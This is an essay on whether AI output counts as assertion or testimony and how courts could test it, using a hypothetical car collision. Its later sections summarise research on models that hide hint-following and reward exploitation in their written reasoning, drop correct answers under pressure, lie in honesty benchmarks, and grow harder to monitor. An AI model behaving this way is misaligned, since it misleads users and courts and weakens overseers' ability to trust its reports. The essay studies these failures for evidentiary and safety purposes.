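1. To assert something, one must be answerable for it.
2. To be answerable, one must be open to sanctions that matter to one.
3. Current AI systems are not open to sanctions that matter to them.

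If all three are true, current AI systems assert nothing.

Sparrow and Flenady defend the first premise with Robert Brandom's theory of language. For Brandom, asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons and to accepting what follows from it. He imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but does not pick up a favorite toy and run. The child therefore does not really mean that the house is on fire.

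Not every theory of assertion makes responsibility this central. *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) lists several rival rules, such as that one must assert only what is true, what one has warrant for, or what one knows. Rules like these set a standard for assertions without specifying who must answer for those that fall short. Defenders of the first premise can reply that only a speaker who is subject to a rule can break it, and that a speaker who can't be held to the rule is not really subject to it.

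*The Polite Liar* (2025) already applies these rules to chatbots. Its example is a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The paper regards this as an assertion, because the model presents itself as in a position to know, and criticizes the model for making it without justification. Sparrow and Flenady would conclude that the model has asserted nothing. *The Polite Liar* accurately describes what a user hears, but a speaker can sound committed without being committed, as an actor does on stage. To show that the model makes a commitment, the paper would need to explain who owes the user a justification.

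The second premise needs care, because people often assert things when nobody can punish them. Lawlor describes a dying woman who confesses to a crime. Her listener has her word, even though nobody can do much to her afterwards. An anonymous letter-writer may also be safe from punishment. The premise is more plausible if it concerns the kind of speaker someone is, since the dying woman belongs to a community whose members can hold each other to what they say.

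Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for assertion: people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and that some chatbots may be sensitive to this because developers use people's assessments of answers to adjust a model during training. They think current chatbots fail only the last condition.

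Butlin and Viebahn support that condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. After enough people press the button to report wrong readings, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to a loss of credibility, but it still does not seem to assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that this is because a bad reputation does not matter to the thermometer.

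Williams and Bayne point out that the thermometer also cannot defend or explain a reading, switch between stating and joking, or understand its output. If it could do all of these, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing. The example therefore shows that assertion requires more than responding to feedback, but not that the further requirement is having something to lose.

Someone might also reply that training is a sanction, and that users impose another when they stop believing a chatbot. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what sanctions are for. If they are meant to make speakers more accurate, training can do that without anything mattering to the system. Retraining an assistant that has misread a hundred traffic lights may well make it more accurate. But Butlin and Viebahn require that the agents a system interacts with be able to sanction it, and the grey car's driver cannot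 retrain the assistant. He can refuse to believe it and persuade other people to do the same, but then the company loses customers, and it is hard to see what the assistant loses.

So training and distrust may provide much of the accuracy that sanctions provide among people, but they do not give a wronged listener a way to hold the speaker to its word. That gap is serious on the assurance view and much less so on the reliability view.

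The third premise is the most plausible for an ordinary chatbot. Butlin and Viebahn do not offer a full theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations also does not carry a damaged reputation from one user to the next.

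Sparrow and Flenady give a more contentious reason for the premise. They argue that people understand remorse and punishment through expressive faces and bodies, and that it is unclear what it would mean for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. They acknowledge that many philosophers would reject this link between minds and bodies, but their main argument needs only the more common view that machines are not full moral agents.

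The premise could become harder to defend for AI agents that remember their past work and pursue goals over long periods. Suppose a company took away some of an agent's tools each time someone caught it making a false report, and the agent needed those tools to reach its goal. The agent might then protect its reputation as carefully as a human contractor would. Whether its reputation would matter to it depends on whether pursuing a goal is a way of caring about something, which Butlin and Viebahn's account leaves open.

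The argument gives good reason to think that today's chatbots do not give anyone their word. It is less convincing as proof that they assert nothing, because someone who thinks assertion is mainly about aiming at the truth can reject the first premise. Butlin and Viebahn themselves accept that models trained for correctness may have the function of describing how things are.

### Whether a company speaks through its system

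If the assistant cannot answer for its words, perhaps its maker asserts them through it. Nickel compares artificial speech to the words of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words in the store, but the request is her father's. Similarly, an airline might be the one telling passengers, through artificial speech, that a flight leaves from gate 12.

The comparison works well when the company holds the view that its system expresses. Williams and Bayne discuss a proposal by Mitchell Green and Jan Michel about a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. If the department has endorsed whatever the system produces, the department can be identified as the speaker. With a general-purpose chatbot, often nobody holds the view that it expresses. The assistant's maker has no opinion about the light at this junction and probably does not know about the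 crash.

Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem for the proxy theory, which Williams and Bayne also discuss. A spokesperson who reads from a script only delivers someone else's assertion, while one who decides what to say makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks. A chatbot composes its own replies, so it looks more like the second kind of spokesperson. But that role requires the ability to assert things, so the proxy theory would presuppose that chatbots have this ability, which it was meant to avoid having to prove.

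A company can take responsibility for its chatbot's statements without having made them. It can promise to do so, and the law can make it pay for errors even without a promise. Similarly, a thermometer's maker may offer refunds for wrong readings without telling any parent that a child has a fever.

### Respect, pretense and partial assertion

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that chatbots assert anything. His argument, which does not rely on sanctions, begins with H. P. Grice's theory that conversation is cooperative. A cooperative speaker takes the listener's purpose into account and tries to get things right for the listener. Almotahari calls this attitude "discursive respect" and thinks that people normally pass on knowledge by assertion only because they are capable of such respect.

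Almotahari then argues that chatbots lack discursive respect. He holds that people who benefit from a partner's respect in a joint project owe respect in return, and that they are "mooching" if they don't give it. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them the same. He thinks users don't owe chatbots this respect, and concludes that chatbots don't have it for users.

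He also responds to the view that chatbots do not assert but "quasi-assert", and inform people just as well. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, he argues, chatbots cannot do it either. If it does not, they pass on information differently from people, perhaps as a clock does.

The weakest step is the inference from what users owe chatbots to what chatbots have. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to weigh something properly when deciding what to do and then to act accordingly. Someone who thinks that a chatbot weighs a user's purposes could agree that it fits this definition but deny that this creates a moral obligation. Courtroom testimony is also a hard case for the theory, because jurors can learn from what a hostile witness asserts even if she does everything possible to be unhelpful. Almotahari could reply that uncooperative speech makes sense only against a background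 of cooperation, but the theory would then depend heavily on how much of that background a particular speaker must share.

Fintan Mallory, by contrast, thinks that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, much as a cardboard box can be a fire engine. This explains how someone can talk naturally to a machine without believing it is a person. Williams and Bayne object that this view treats chatbots like calculators, when chatbots are closer to human speakers than calculators are, in substance as well as appearance.

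Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting, although she may only partly understand the word and has little idea of what listeners know. Williams and Bayne call her a "proto-asserter" and think chatbots are proto-asserters too, with a different mixture of abilities. There is some evidence that chatbots have internal states resembling beliefs and intentions. They also defend and explain their claims far better than toddlers do, though toddlers probably come closer to full assertion in other ways.

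Green and Michel disagree, holding that one either asserts something or does not, as with promising or betting. Betting is a good example for them, because it is hard to imagine someone owing part of a debt because they had only partly placed the bet. But assertion has more components than betting, and children seem to acquire them gradually. If Williams and Bayne are right, there may be no clear answer to whether the assistant asserted that the light was red, but there is still a clear answer to which of a speaker's abilities it has.

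### What the theories imply for the assistant's reply

Applied to the assistant's reply that the grey car entered on red, the theories give different results.

| Theory | What it requires | What follows for the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moran | A speaker who freely takes responsibility for the truth | It is not testimony, though it may be evidence, like a reading |
| Lackey | A person's words that reliably track the truth | It is not testimony, since the assistant is not a person |
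| Sosa | A source that would not easily have been wrong | It can give knowledge if the assistant is reliable in conditions like these |
| Goldberg | A speaker whose forming of beliefs is open to criticism | The driver needs his own grounds for relying on it |
| Freiman and Miller | Designed resemblance to testimony and a similar norm of accuracy | It is quasi-testimony if it meets that norm |
| Butlin and Viebahn | A descriptive function and openness to sanction | It is not an assertion |
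| Williams and Bayne | Enough of the features of full assertion, each in sufficient degree | It is a proto-assertion |

The theories disagree more about what to call the reply than about whether to believe it. If the assistant read the signal from a clear camera frame, Moran can accept the reply as good evidence, and Sosa can accept it as a source of knowledge. If the assistant invented the reply, the driver has no good reason to believe it under either theory.

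The assistant's reports about itself are harder to assess, for example if it adds, "I saw the signal change." *The Inconsistency Critique* argues that people are inconsistent when they accept AI systems' statements about facts as testimony but dismiss their statements about inner states. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives a reason for treating some of these statements differently. The study traced the origin of chatbots' denials of consciousness and found that the usual wording was almost absent from the vast body of text the models first learned from, but common in the small set of example conversations developers used later. Further training then suppressed claims to be conscious.

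Šekrst takes two conditions from the philosophy of testimony for a self-report to be evidence of an inner state. The words must refer to that state, and the state must help to cause them. If a model denies being conscious because of its training examples, it would do so whether or not it was conscious, so the denial is very weak evidence. The same test applies to an assistant's statement "I saw the signal change." If "I saw" refers to the processing of a camera frame, and that processing led the assistant to say it, the phrase is useful evidence of how the assistant reached its answer. If the assistant says "I saw" in every accident report because its training examples did, the phrase is worthless as evidence. Engineers could investigate this by changing the footage and checking whether the words change, without deciding whether the assistant sees anything.

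### What the law can decide without an answer

Courts do not have to wait for philosophers to agree. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind. In contract, tort, corporate and criminal law, courts infer intent, attribute it and sometimes treat it as a fiction, because doing so helps them decide which acts have legal effect and who is to blame. In law, a company can intend to deceive its customers although it has no mind apart from those of the people in it.

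A legislature could treat assertion the same way by extending the hearsay rule to AI output that reads as a factual claim. This would settle which procedure applies, but not whether the system had asserted anything in Moran's sense or in Butlin and Viebahn's. Roth's argument for testing a machine's credibility also does not require the machine to be a person.

Many practical questions also don't depend on the philosophical one. How the system works and what a fair trial requires determine whether the assistant misreads signals in the rain, whether the grey car's driver may run it on altered footage, and whether its maker must keep the version that gave the reply. A judge who thinks the assistant is a proto-asserter could give the same answers as one who thinks it is a complicated gauge.

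Whether an AI system can assert anything matters more to the argument that a defendant has a right to face an accuser. Coleman values confrontation partly because the accuser has to repeat or withdraw the accusation in front of the defendant. If an AI system cannot be answerable for what it says, putting it on a screen in the courtroom would not serve that purpose, however well it answered questions. Prosecutors might conclude that there is no accuser to confront. Sparrow and Flenady's view suggests otherwise, because they hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only when one or more people accept responsibility for them.

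This seems too strong as a general theory of knowledge. A hiker who finds a working thermometer in an abandoned hut has some reason to believe its reading, even if nobody accepts responsibility for it. It is more persuasive as a rule for criminal trials, where the state asks a jury to convict someone based on the output. The rule would favor a witness such as Coleman's analyst, who adopts a machine's report after reviewing it.

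## Whether an AI system can be cross-examined

The grey car's driver and any analyst who adopts the assistant's report both need a way to check it, and the obvious way is to question the assistant. The federal rules committee assumed that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, and *Why Black Box Ai Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases* gives the reason that nobody can say how or why an opaque system made a mistake. e-Discovery Team's *Cross-Examine Your AI* (2025), a lawyer's advice to other lawyers, disagrees and says that a chatbot's inventions "collapse under even moderate questioning." That may be true when a chatbot cites a case, because a lawyer can look up whether the case exists. Questioning helps less with the color of a traffic light when no other record of it survives.

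### What the questions are for

Suppose the bystander had come to court. The lawyer for the grey car's driver could ask where she was standing and whether a bus had blocked her view, which might show that she missed something. He could read out an earlier account that contradicts her testimony, or ask if she knows the blue car's driver. He could also ask how she knows the light was red, since she may have inferred it from the cars that had started to move.

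None of this has to happen aloud in a courtroom. *Beyond Cross-Examination* describes cross-examination as a form of discovery (the process by which parties obtain information from each other) that takes place in real time at trial. It suggests requiring laboratories to keep and hand over their maintenance and contamination logs for cases in which a drug chemist has forgotten the test she certified.

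On that view, the assistant's opponent needs only some way to get the same information. The opponent can question the model that made the statement, rerun it on altered inputs, inspect its logs and internal workings, or question someone who knows the model. Questioning the model is the easiest of these methods and, on the evidence so far, the least informative.

### Asking the model how it knows

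If the lawyer asks the assistant how it knew that the light was red, it will give a fluent answer. Researchers call the answer "faithful" if it describes what produced the original statement.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a suggestion that the user favored one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer, on average, than those that disclosed it, so detail is not a sign of candor. When training taught models to exploit hints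 for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

These models can follow a hint and then give a different reason for their answer, like an eyewitness who picks the photograph an officer nodded at and then says he recognized the man's eyes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites classic experiments from 1977 in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them. But an experimenter can ask a model the same question again without the hint, which nobody can do with an eyewitness who has already seen the nod.

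Young repeated the test on twelve models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1, in 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size. Models disclosed hints about what the user believed 53.9 percent of the time, among the lowest rates for any type of hint. This is worrying for the collision case because the blue car's driver may have asked the assistant to confirm that the other man had run the light.

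Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' working but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, so an opponent who saw only the reply would miss most of the acknowledgments. The percentages are uncertain, since three automatic methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of nearly 60 points.

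Developers may be able to improve on these figures. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning the factors that influenced its decision and leaving out those that did not. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that faithful self-reports lagged far behind good decisions during training, then appeared abruptly. A model could therefore be very good at reading traffic signals but bad at explaining how it read one. Meanwhile, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving AI agent from its actions or written reasoning are weakening in frontier models.

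### Whether a model can observe its own workings

A model might explain itself badly because it has no access to the processing that produced its answer. Ordinary conversation cannot show whether it has that access, because a model has read many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts and can imitate them. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore planted something for the model to find, in experiments that first appeared in 2025 (Lindsey 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

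In one example, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text, leaving a pattern that represented capitals or shouting. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named injected patterns about 20 percent of the time when Lindsey used the right depth and strength. They detected the patterns before these had affected any words the models could have read back. Lindsey concluded that some self-observation is real but that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even in successful trials, the experiment confirmed only the detection and the name, so a model may have made up other details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

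In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's earlier reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently drawn on its earlier internal activity and not just on the transcript. But a lawyer who asked "Did you mean to say that?" could get a sincere-looking "yes" about words that somebody else had inserted.

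Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same ability in open models and traced part of the mechanism behind it. Under several wordings of the question, the models never reported an injection when there had been none. The ability came from the later stages of training, and ordinary safety training partly hid it. Removing an internal pattern linked to refusing requests raised one model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 percent.

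Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this amounts to self-observation. In Lindsey's design, a model that detected only that something was odd would score as well as one that detected tampering. So they added trials that used an unusual prompt to push the model toward a concept, without tampering with its internal activity. Four open models still often reported an injection, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's model because it was not accessible outside Anthropic.

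A model's inferences from its own text can look like self-knowledge. For example, a model can sometimes tell from its text whether its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, was high or low. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that a different model, given the same prompt and text, can tell equally well. However, Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a specially trained model predicted its own behavior better than an equally informed outside model did.

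All these tasks are much simpler than explaining why a particular camera frame led to the answer "red". A court should treat the assistant's explanation only as a lead, which an expert can check by rerunning the model.

### Pressing the model

Cross-examiners also press witnesses, hoping they will abandon a false account. This would work on a model only if pressing it changed its wrong answers much more often than its right ones.

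In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models, all now well behind the frontier, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Following up with "Are you sure?" and a request to reconsider changed 4 to 11 percent of the answers. A flat contradiction changed 15 to 34 percent, and average accuracy fell from 60.4 to 54.2 percent. The models abandoned a right answer about three times as often as they corrected a wrong one. In an earlier experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, with ten models and other tasks, a bare "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of answers. Rates this different suggest that a particular model's reaction should be measured rather than assumed.

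American courts generally allow leading questions on cross-examination, which gives lawyers a further advantage. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared objections that only said the model was wrong with objections that also named another answer. In small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that agreed with the questioner by 14 to 50 percentage points. A model asked "The light was green, wasn't it?" might therefore answer "green" because the question suggested it, regardless of the light's actual color.

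Challenging a model can also make its answers more accurate. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers and did not lead them to correct wrong ones, but *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that the result depends on how much the model may write before giving its final answer. Lee told small models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for only 96 tokens (word fragments), one of them, Qwen3-4B, became slightly less accurate. With room for 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned about 14 percent of its right ones. Because only 66 percent of its initial answers were right, the corrections outnumbered the new errors, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

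Lee's rule for when a challenge helps calculates the change in accuracy as (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, where *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *c* is the share of wrong answers that a challenge corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers that it breaks. A more accurate model has more right answers that a challenge can break. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time about whether a light was red or green, and reacts to a challenge at the rates just given. Out of 1,000 answers, it would correct about 43 of its 100 wrong ones and abandon about 122 of its 900 right ones. Accuracy would fall to about 82 percent, and roughly three quarters of the reversals would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

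So if the grey car's lawyer got this model to take back "red", the light would still probably have been red, but a jury that watched the model back down might well conclude that it was not. Rates in real cases would vary with the subject. On science questions that were easier for it, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6 percent of its right answers. Current frontier models may also abandon right answers less often than the small and older models in these experiments. A reversal means little until someone has measured how often the same model reverses itself when it is right.

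### Asking the same question again

Contradictions damage a human witness's credibility because someone who remembers an event should describe it in roughly the same way twice. A model can contradict itself simply because it chooses words partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers, with different explanations, to an identical input. In *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, McLane asks how much of this variation a court should tolerate. The judge in *Matter of Weber* held differences of about 0.3 percent against Copilot but left that question unclear.

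*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models of November 2026 answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right on every repeated attempt at every variant. The failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use because the exam started from questions that at least one leading model had gotten wrong. But 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. Reading a traffic signal from a camera frame also depends on visual perception.

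A lawyer could try to correct such slips by asking several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose again that a model is right 90 percent of the time about whether a light was red or green, and that the lawyer asks it three times. If its errors are independent, the probability that all three answers are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243. The majority answer is therefore right 97.2 percent of the time.

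Now suppose the model always makes the same mistake on the same footage, perhaps because it confuses the next lane's signal with the one facing the grey car. The three answers then always agree, and the majority is right 90 percent of the time, just as if the lawyer had asked once. If half of the errors repeat and the other half are random, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time.

Consistency is therefore weak evidence of truth, because a model that misreads the signal can give the same wrong answer three times. Conflicting answers are more informative, since at least one of them must be wrong. An expert could test how reliable repeated answers are by running the model several times on each of hundreds of clips in which the color of the light is known, and counting how often it repeats a wrong answer.

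The party offering the evidence can also make a model's answers look consistent by setting its temperature to zero. The model then picks the most likely next word each time, so it will usually give the same answer to the same question. The assistant could say "red" twenty times out of twenty even though it had assigned "green" almost the same probability. A court that hears about repeated answers needs to know the temperature at which the model produced them.

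### Changing what the model sees

Rerunning a model on altered inputs serves most of the purposes of a lawyer's questions about perception and bias. To learn whether the bystander's friendship with the blue car's driver influenced her account, a lawyer would ideally have her watch the same crash without knowing the driver. An expert can do something close to this with the assistant by giving it the original footage and replacing the driver's question with a neutral one, or by repeating the question as if the grey car's driver had asked it.

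Suppose the assistant answers "red" 19 times out of 20 when the question accuses the grey car's driver, and 8 times out of 20 when it is neutral. The accusation would then account for much of the original answer, whatever reasons the assistant gave. To test whether the assistant perceived the signal, an expert could blur it or change it to green and leave the rest of the footage unchanged.

Each version would need to be run more than once. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies to every prompt because a model that gives way 20 percent of the time still holds firm in its most likely reply, so a test that collected only that reply would miss the problem.

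Small changes can also mislead the tester. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the objection to the original question, one model gave way 19 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often. An expert should therefore change only one part of the conversation at a time. It would also help if the experts on both sides wrote down their tests in advance and disclosed every run. Otherwise, the grey car's expert could try a thousand variants and show the jury only the one that produced "green", just as the blue car's driver could keep asking until he heard "red".

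### Logs, internals and people

Some facts are easier to learn from records than from any witness. A log may show whether the assistant opened a camera frame before it answered. If it didn't open one, its reply was not based on the camera's images, and the lawyer doesn't need to ask how well it could see. If an agent reports that it ran some tests and they passed, its command log would show whether it ran them.

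A model's internal activity is much harder to interpret. Lee compared the internal patterns associated with abandoning right answers and with correcting wrong ones, and found a similarity of 0.785 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. This looked like evidence of a shared cause, but the same calculation gave values from 0.6 to 0.9 when Lee shuffled the labels at random, so Lee withdrew the measurement. An expert who tells a jury that a model's internals show it "saw red" should have to report a similar check.

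Questioning a person, such as Coleman's proximate witness, can reveal what people did with the system, but it cannot replace access to the system itself. Roth describes a Pennsylvania case from the 1980s about Applecrash, a program that estimated how fast a car had been going in a collision. The court admitted the estimate without making the party offering it disclose the program's processes before trial, reasoning that the other side could cross-examine the human expert who had relied on it. That expert could at least have explained the physics behind such an estimate, but an expert who relies on a neural network often cannot give an equivalent explanation.

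### What a developer would have to keep

In his 1976 dissent in *Perma Research*, Judge Van Graafeiland would have given opponents a chance before trial to "examine and test the inputs, program and outputs". To allow this for the assistant, its maker would have to keep several things it might otherwise discard.

The maker would need to keep the exact version of the model. A product name does not identify the version, because a company can replace the model behind the name. The maker would also need to keep the settings, including the temperature and the limit on reply length, which in Lee's experiments determined whether a challenge improved the answers. Even with the same version and settings, the model may not repeat a reply word for word. Lee found that changing the batch size (the number of questions the computer processes together) changed a few answers that had been nearly tied. The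 opponent should therefore be able to run the model many times and report the spread of answers.

The record should contain the whole conversation, any stored notes about the user, and any instructions that the maker or the car company gave the assistant without showing the driver. An instruction to support the owner in disputes would be as relevant as the bystander's friendship with the driver. If the model wrote out its reasoning, the maker should keep that too, because Young's results suggest that the reasoning mentions influences that the final answer leaves out.

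Tool records are the timestamped camera frames, sensor readings and search results that the assistant obtained. They show what information the assistant could have used in its answer, and they make a fair rerun possible. If the assistant had searched the web for reports of the crash, the same search a year later might return different pages, so the expert would need to give the assistant the original ones.

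The opponent then needs permission to use all this. The maker could provide access without handing over the model, by hosting the preserved version and letting the expert submit altered footage and questions under a court order that protected trade secrets and the driver's private conversations. Checking claims about the model's internal activity would require deeper access, since outputs alone are not enough.

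A car could automatically save the conversation and a few minutes of video whenever it detected a collision, at little cost. Keeping every retired model in working order would cost more, but a maker could store the files and restore a version only when a court asked for it. If the maker has deleted the version that gave the reply, the grey car's driver can test only its replacement, and even a perfect score on that test would not show that the original read this signal correctly.

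## What guarantees of honesty an AI system can offer

A witness must swear or affirm that she will tell the truth before she testifies in court. The oath gives her a reason, through conscience or fear of a perjury charge, to say what she believes even when a lie would help a friend. An AI assistant may have no conscience, and nobody can jail it. Any substitute for the oath would have to come from how the assistant's maker trained it and what tests reveal about it.

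### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

A source is accurate if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. It is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the statements it makes with 80 percent confidence are true. A source can have one of these qualities without the others. If the assistant mistakes the next lane's signal for the grey car's and reports "red", it is honest but inaccurate. If it says "definitely red" when it is right about such signals only 60 percent of the time, it is poorly calibrated, whether or not it is honest. If it reads the signal as green but says "red" to please its owner, it is dishonest, even if it misread the signal and the light was red.

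Poor calibration can look like lying. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that had to judge whether conclusions followed logically. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A classifier that read the model's internal activity separated valid from invalid conclusions far better, with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random example of what it is looking for above a random example of the opposite, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

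The model seemed to hold more information than its answers showed, but much of it was already in the relative weight it gave to "yes" and "no", which alone achieved 0.887. Correcting its bias toward "yes" with a single number raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. That correction is more like adjusting a scale that reads heavy than catching a liar. The result also gives developers a reason to record the probabilities behind an answer, which a transcript leaves out.

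### What a motive does to the odds

Suppose a hypothetical face-recognition system outputs "match" for 95 percent of true matches and 2 percent of non-matches. That output is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely if the suspect is the person in the picture as if he or she is not, so it multiplies the odds of a true match by 47.5. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 10, they rise to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83 percent.

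Now suppose the source has a motive to say "match" and does so in half of the non-matches. It may be just as good at recognizing faces, and it still says "match" in 95 percent of true matches. But that answer now multiplies the odds of a true match by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9, so the same starting odds of 1 to 10 become 0.19 to 1, a probability of about 16 percent.

Even a suspicion of a motive lowers the multiplier considerably. If there is one chance in ten that the source has the motive, the expected rate of false matches is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 percent, and the multiplier falls from 47.5 to about 14.

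For a court, the practical value of honesty is that a source's error rate does not depend on who benefits from its answer. Otherwise, a maker could properly measure an error rate of 2 percent in neutral tests, and the rate could still be 50 percent for a customer who gains from a match.

A listener can sometimes correct for a motive. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models had an incentive to shift a listener's estimate of a number. By default, they added their bias to the true figure. If the figure was 50 and the bias was 10, they reported 60, and a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. This does not work for a report of "match" or "red". The multiplier of 1.9 already allows for the motive, and the listener can recover nothing more from the word alone. The listener also has to know about the bias, and the grey car's driver may not know what the car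 company told the assistant to do.

### A standard for negligent falsehood

The influential proposal *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) argues that AI systems should meet a standard of truthfulness, which depends on whether their statements are true, not on what the systems believe. It gives several reasons for not relying on honesty alone. Beliefs are hard to check, and a developer who wanted a system that could lie might build one that nobody could interpret. Different parts of a large system can also hold different beliefs, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false.

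Their most interesting reason is what they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for saying something false and for being honest, the system can do both by coming to believe the falsehood. An assistant trained on car owners' approval might come to believe that other drivers are at fault, and it would then pass every test of whether it says what it believes.

Since no system can always be right, Evans and colleagues propose a rule against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognized as such. The test depends on what information the system had and what AI of its time could do with it, not on why the system made the statement. If the assistant had a clear camera frame showing green and said "red", the statement would be negligent. It would not be negligent if the assistant had relied on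 footage that someone had tampered with in a way no current system could detect. A statement that is probably true can also break the rule if its wording suggests much more confidence than the evidence supports.

To apply the standard, certification bodies would assess whether a system was robustly truthful, and adjudication bodies would judge statements that someone had challenged. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. In a trial, an adjudicator would also have to find out what color the light was, which the court is already trying to do. Certification would be more useful, because a certifier can test the assistant at junctions where the answer is known.

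Since 2021, the technical side of this program has advanced further than the institutional side. Researchers have built honesty tests and lie detectors, and developers have written honesty rules for their own models. Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research test some models before release, but no recognized body seems to certify chatbots as truthful or to rule on disputed AI statements.

### Measuring lies under pressure

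The best-known honesty test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), measures whether a model's statements match its beliefs, which Evans and colleagues thought too hard to build a standard on. It compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The testers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the test treats them as the model's belief. A separate "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a falsehood would be useful, such as writing a press statement. The test counts the model as lying if it then contradicts its belief, even if the belief was wrong.

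The ten models in the published ranking lied in 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 percent (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. An automated judge scored the responses and agreed with hand labels on 86.4 percent of a sample of 150, so small differences between models mean little.

Ren and colleagues also tried something close to an oath, adding an instruction to be honest and truthful before each pressure prompt. This raised the honesty scores of two small models, already old at the time, by 12.2 and 8.8 points, but many of their answers were still lies.

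Newer models do better on the benchmark. *smarter models lie less*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet in "thinking" mode avoided lying in 95 percent of examples. It also reports that more capable models now tended to lie less, reversing the earlier pattern, although Gemini 2.5 Pro lied unusually often for its ability. But the score counts evasion as not lying, so a model can improve its score by dodging the question. Scale Labs, which helped create the benchmark, also says that the human writers designed the prompts to trip up a list of older models. Newer models may therefore find them easier to resist. Results also vary with the models tested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment with the same framework in which about 83 percent yielded to pressure.

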